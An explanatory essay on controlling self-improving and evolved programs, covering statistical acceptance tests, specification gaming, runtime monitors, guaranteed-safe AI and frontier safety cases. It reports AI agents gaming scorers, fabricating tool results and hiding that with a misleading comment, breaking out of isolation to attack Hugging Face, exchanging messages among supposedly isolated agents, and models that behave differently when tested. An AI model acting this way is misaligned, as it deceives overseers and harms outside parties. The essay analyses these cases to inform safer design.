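Proof preserves a goal better than selection does. A Gödel machine evaluates each rewrite by its current utility function, so it will replace that function only if it can prove that doing so serves the existing goal. Selection preserves only what affects the score. If an agent normally asks before deleting files, but none of the tests involve deletion, a rewrite could remove this behavior without lowering the score.

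This contrast favours proof too much if "goal" means what the designers intended. If they had used the marker check as a Gödel machine's utility function, removing the markers would have increased its utility, and the machine could have proved this and made the change. Such a proof guarantees only that a change serves the utility function as written, including any mistakes in it.

The contrast also leaves out methods that combine testing with a mathematical guarantee. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence for each change and limit the chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement. If the limit is 5 per cent, one option is to allow the kth test an error rate of

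0.05 / (k(k + 1))

These rates add up to no more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are. The first test gets 2.5 per cent and the tenth about 0.045 per cent.

The system can treat the evidence as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and compares the new version with the current one on randomly chosen tasks. It might multiply the stake by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds, halve it when only the current version does, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If the new version is no better, the stake won't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A stake of 40 is therefore enough to pass the first test. Reaching it from the start takes ten wins in a row, while the tenth test requires a larger stake, which takes 19.

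Such strict tests can require many comparisons. For a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons, a formula from Wu and colleagues gives a number that is enough for an 80 per cent chance of accepting a real improvement. By this formula, the tenth test needs about 3,300 comparisons for an improvement of 10 percentage points and about 82,000 for one of 2 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer. But when Wu and colleagues simulated a system that adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks, about three-quarters of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

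Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, settle for limiting the share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. Their method, TRUST, lets a language model suggest which changes should face an easier test. Bad suggestions can waste the error allowance but can't invalidate the guarantee, which assumes that reusing test tasks inflates scores by no more than a set amount. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 45.59 per cent of the changes accepted by a simple "keep it if it scores higher" rule made the system worse, compared with 2.78 per cent of those accepted by TRUST.

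These methods solve the problem of noisy tests, but not of tests that measure the wrong thing. The agent that removed the markers did score higher, and a statistical certificate would have confirmed it. Wu and colleagues also forbid the system to rewrite the code that evaluates changes, because their guarantee would not hold otherwise. The system can therefore modify itself only within limits that someone else has set.

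### How much AI development does AI do?

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". By this loose definition, it is already happening. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

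The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

Calling the loop self-sustaining is a much stronger claim, because each generation would have to produce the next without people supplying the direction or fixing the mistakes. The reported shares don't show that this happens. Even if models did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

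A loop that runs without human help can still level off. If the first round adds 10 points to some score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. Whether the gains shrink or grow depends on how good each version is at improving the next, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine results suggest that ordinary benchmark scores measure this ability poorly. *Hyperagents* measured it more directly, by testing whether evolved procedures produced better programs on a new task, but kept the underlying language model fixed. Developers could run a similar test on their own models by giving successive generations the same research budget and comparing the successors they produce.

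## How can designers control what they could not specify?

A fitness function specifies what a search will reward. This can easily differ from what designers want, since they often turn to search because they can't write down everything they want. Selection then favours whatever scores well, as it did when a coding agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed its made-up tool results.

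*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. (Joel Lehman is not the Lehman who divided programs into three classes.) Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests did not check that every input item appeared in the output, which a complete specification of sorting also requires.

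Changing the measure can replace one loophole with another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some did nearly ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. These creatures kicked the foot of the pole up and fell over head first, which raised the foot high in the air without a jump.

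In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers that the researchers kept in text files. One program deleted the files. The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the program and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

The editors picked the best of 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens, but they think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. In the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. They had to look at the programs first, since the scores gave no sign that the programs were still broken.

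### Agents that studied their scorer

Evolution finds such loopholes by chance, whereas a language model can look for them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

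The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to see how they had got each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents put a great deal of effort into evading one they had only imagined. A better scorer might not have prevented this.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents, in their written reasoning, most often gave learning about the scorer as their reason for joining. Written reasoning is useful evidence of a motive, but it may leave things out. The records were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

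### Programs simple enough to analyse

Designers can prevent surprises by searching only among programs of a kind that people can check. Suppose an evolved program sets a valve according to a dozen sensor readings, and the designers require it to be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a fixed setting. If the tree has 1,000 endings, an engineer can prove that the valve never opens more than 80 per cent by checking the setting at each one, without understanding the purpose of the questions. The proofs about collision-avoidance networks relied on a similar restriction, since all 45 networks were small and had the same simple structure.

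Some jobs don't fit into a restricted form. One line of Python can compute the parity of 30 conditions, but a decision tree that does the same needs 2^30 endings, over a billion. The restriction also has to cover everything the program can start. If one of the tree's endings is "run this script", the tree is as hard to analyse as the script.

The engineer's proof covers only the valve, so if a blockage makes a setting of 60 per cent dangerous, the program can burst the pipe without breaking the rule.

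### Forbidding a few outcomes

Designers often know what a program must never do before they can describe everything it should do. For example, traffic lights at a crossroads must never be green on both roads at once. A designer can enforce this rule and let evolution find the best times to change the lights. But lights that stay red forever also obey the rule, so the designer still needs a fitness function that rewards keeping traffic moving. The search will also exploit any gap in the rule that raises fitness.

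When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Charles Ofria, whose work is also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to rule out mutations that made them copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

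Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

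His first two attempts enforced the rule only in a test, which favored organisms that behaved differently there. A list of prohibitions also covers only what its designers have thought of, and few people would think to forbid a program from deleting the answer files until one had done it.

### When checking is easier than producing

A designer who can recognise a right answer doesn't have to trust the program that produced it. Checking that a million numbers are in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting them by comparison takes at least 18.5 million in the worst case. An empty list would pass this check, so the checker can also require the program to report where each number stood in the original list, and confirm that each position occurs exactly once. If the output fails the check or arrives too late, the system runs an ordinary sorting program instead. The combined system always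 sorts correctly, and the designer can prove this without knowing anything about the evolved part.

Formal proofs are the most general example, because a short program can check each line no matter how someone found the proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for a person to read, but software can check it.

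Many tasks have no such check. Confirming that a chess move is the best one may take as much searching as finding it. Developers have no formal test for whether a summary of a medical report is good, so they often use another language model, whose behaviour nobody specified either, to judge the summaries.

Checks on single outputs also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. For example, a limit of £10,000 per order does not stop a trading program from placing a thousand orders.

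### A simple controller in reserve

If an action's effects depend on what happens next, checking the action alone isn't enough. Engineers can instead prove that a simple controller is safe, keep it in reserve, and let a complicated one act only while the simple one could still take over in time. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

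Suppose an evolved program drives a shuttle bus at 20 metres per second, and the reserve controller only brakes, losing 5 metres per second every second. From speed v with braking b, the stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

A monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. Before leaving the evolved program in charge for another tenth of a second, it has to allow for the worst the program could do, which might be to accelerate by 3 metres per second every second. In that time the shuttle would travel 2 metres and speed up from 20 to 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore applies the brakes if the obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres away, a threshold that can be calculated without knowing how the evolved program works.

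The calculation depends on the condition of the road. If ice cuts the braking to 1 metre per second every second, the stopping distance becomes 200 metres. The engineers also assumed that the sensors see every obstacle and that no obstacle moves towards the shuttle.

The method also needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A shuttle can stop, but an aircraft's backup has to be able to fly it. A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse, which helps only if it happens before the answer goes out. Refusing can also do harm, for example when someone asks how to treat a poisoned child.

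### Evolving code that people can read

When a search works on source code, people can read the result, as the researchers did with FunSearch's program for cap sets. But selection does not favour readable code unless someone rewards readability, as Koza's formula for the two spirals showed. Designers can penalise long programs during the search or simplify the result afterwards. GenProg trims each successful patch by removing changes that are unnecessary for passing the tests.

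Reading the code can reveal what the tests missed. A programmer who saw that a patch made a sorting program always return an empty list would reject it immediately. But a comment can mislead readers, like the one that presented the removal of the markers as routine cleanup. Reading also reveals little about an unreadable component, such as a language model. An agent may consist of two hundred clear lines of code that send requests to a language model, but those lines do not determine the model's output.

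Readability matters most for code that people have to maintain, such as a compiler's logic. If evolution only sets the timing of an engine's valves or the size of a video player's buffer, engineers can measure whether the result is better, and it matters little whether anyone knows why.

### Does a controller have to understand what it controls?

People can use most of these methods without understanding the program they want to control. Two results from cybernetics seem to suggest that this can't work.

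One is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby presented in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, that starts at 0. A disturbance turns it to any of the six positions, and a controller who sees where it stopped can turn it on by 0, 2 or 4 steps. From an even position, the controller can bring it back to 0. From an odd position, the best the controller can do is always to bring it to 1. With six disturbances and three responses, two outcomes remain. In general,

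number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

as long as no single response brings two different disturbances to the same outcome. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. To return the dial to 0 every time, the controller would need six responses.

A controller can be simpler than the system it controls if one response brings many disturbances to the same outcome. If the controller also has a button that resets the dial to 0, that button is enough to handle all six disturbances. A fuse likewise has one response to many different faults. Braking a shuttle and blocking a chatbot's answer are responses of this kind. But a controller with so few responses can't keep the system doing something useful whatever happens.

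The law also covers only the number of responses, not the information needed to choose between them. A monitor that can release or block an answer has two responses, but it may be very hard to work out which answers are harmful.

The other result is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

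1. Suppose that in some state the regulator varies between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing one of the two, if it is the right one, would lower the entropy, so the best regulator doesn't vary in this way.
2. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, there is no benefit in using both, and the simplest regulator uses one.
3. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

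Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean only this fixed relation between states and responses. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above that has such a relation, although nothing in it represents the walls or the weather. Even a regulator that gives the same response in every state counts as a model, if that response is always best. Their use of "good" is equally weak, because a regulator that always caused the same disaster would have an outcome entropy of zero, which is the best possible value.

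John Wentworth proved a version with a stronger conclusion in 2021. His regulator has to store its observations before it is given one of many possible goals. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, it has to keep all the information in its observations about the system's state. This is closer to understanding, but it is still knowledge of a state rather than a mechanism, like knowing a car's speed without knowing how its engine works.

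So a controller needs detailed knowledge of a system to pursue many goals in unforeseen situations, but it may need very little to keep the system within a few limits. Neither theorem requires the designer to understand the system, since a controller can also evolve.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods for giving advanced AI systems mathematical guarantees. Each has three components:

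- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier does more computation. For an insulin pump, the world model might describe how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance per day of dangerously low blood sugar. The verifier would have to show that the pump's program stays within this limit, whether or not a person wrote it.

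Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this much assurance. They note that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand. They compare the state of AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

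A critic can object that someone has to write the world model and the safety specification, which brings back the original problem. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, but the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected the model, and the next results broke a different physical law. A verifier could have certified the first arrangement as low-energy, because its energy was low according to the model.

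Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to avoid a large gap between what people specify and what they intend, and that "harm" is hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them. But under the information bound on derived programs, anything in a learned specification that its designers didn't supply must come from data or chance, so nobody would have fully specified the learned specification either.

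They also want the world model to overestimate possible effects wherever feasible. Overestimating is safer but makes the system less useful. If the shuttle's designers assumed that there might always be ice, they would have to limit its speed to about 9 metres per second so that it could stop within 40 metres.

The objection is correct, but it does not make the proposal pointless. Experts can criticise and correct an explicit model of blood sugar, and the same model can be used for many different pumps. The method will probably work best in areas like this, where the science is good and harm is easy to define. A general-purpose assistant is a much harder case, because its effects depend on what millions of people do with its advice.

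### Safety cases

A developer who cannot prove that a system is safe can still make an organised argument that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that gives reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and notes that such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a similar definition, with "acceptably safe" as the standard.

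In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These runs train the most capable models by rewarding successful actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It said that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

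According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training (making models act as intended), containment and monitoring, but not what happens when people use the model. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that someone must write a dissenting report on the flaws in the case for a training run, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case.

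A case like this can do without a full specification of the model's behaviour. Suppose the claim is that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument might include these steps:

- The model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be the design of the network and the failure of determined attempts to break out.
- If it does get out, a monitor will raise an alarm within minutes. The evidence would be the share of staged escapes that the monitor detected.
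- If nobody answers the alarm, the run stops automatically. Engineers can test this by setting off the alarm and not answering.

If containment fails in one run in a thousand and the monitor misses one escape in a thousand, both will fail in one run in a million, provided the failures are independent. But a model that can find an unknown hole in its containment may also be unusually good at avoiding detection, so the real risk could be much higher.

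In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got around their isolation by using a service OpenAI had provided for another purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the incident showed why the company should not rely on containment alone. It also says that responsible training of frontier models should involve no live internet access, and that OpenAI tests its training systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

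Developers also have to keep the monitor's evidence out of the fitness function. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, it could favour models that misbehaved while their written reasoning looked innocent, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that stopped copying themselves while he was measuring them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines address this by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

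Containment provides much less evidence that a model is safe once the model is in use, because it is then meant to affect the outside world. The case for deployment has to rely more on test results and partial explanations of how the model works, which will usually be weaker evidence than containment.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed, on 30 November, that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer might be able to show this even if it could not specify everything the model should do. But the senior leaders with a veto over OpenAI's training runs work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in continuing them. The company said that its pause in September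 had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common industry standards.
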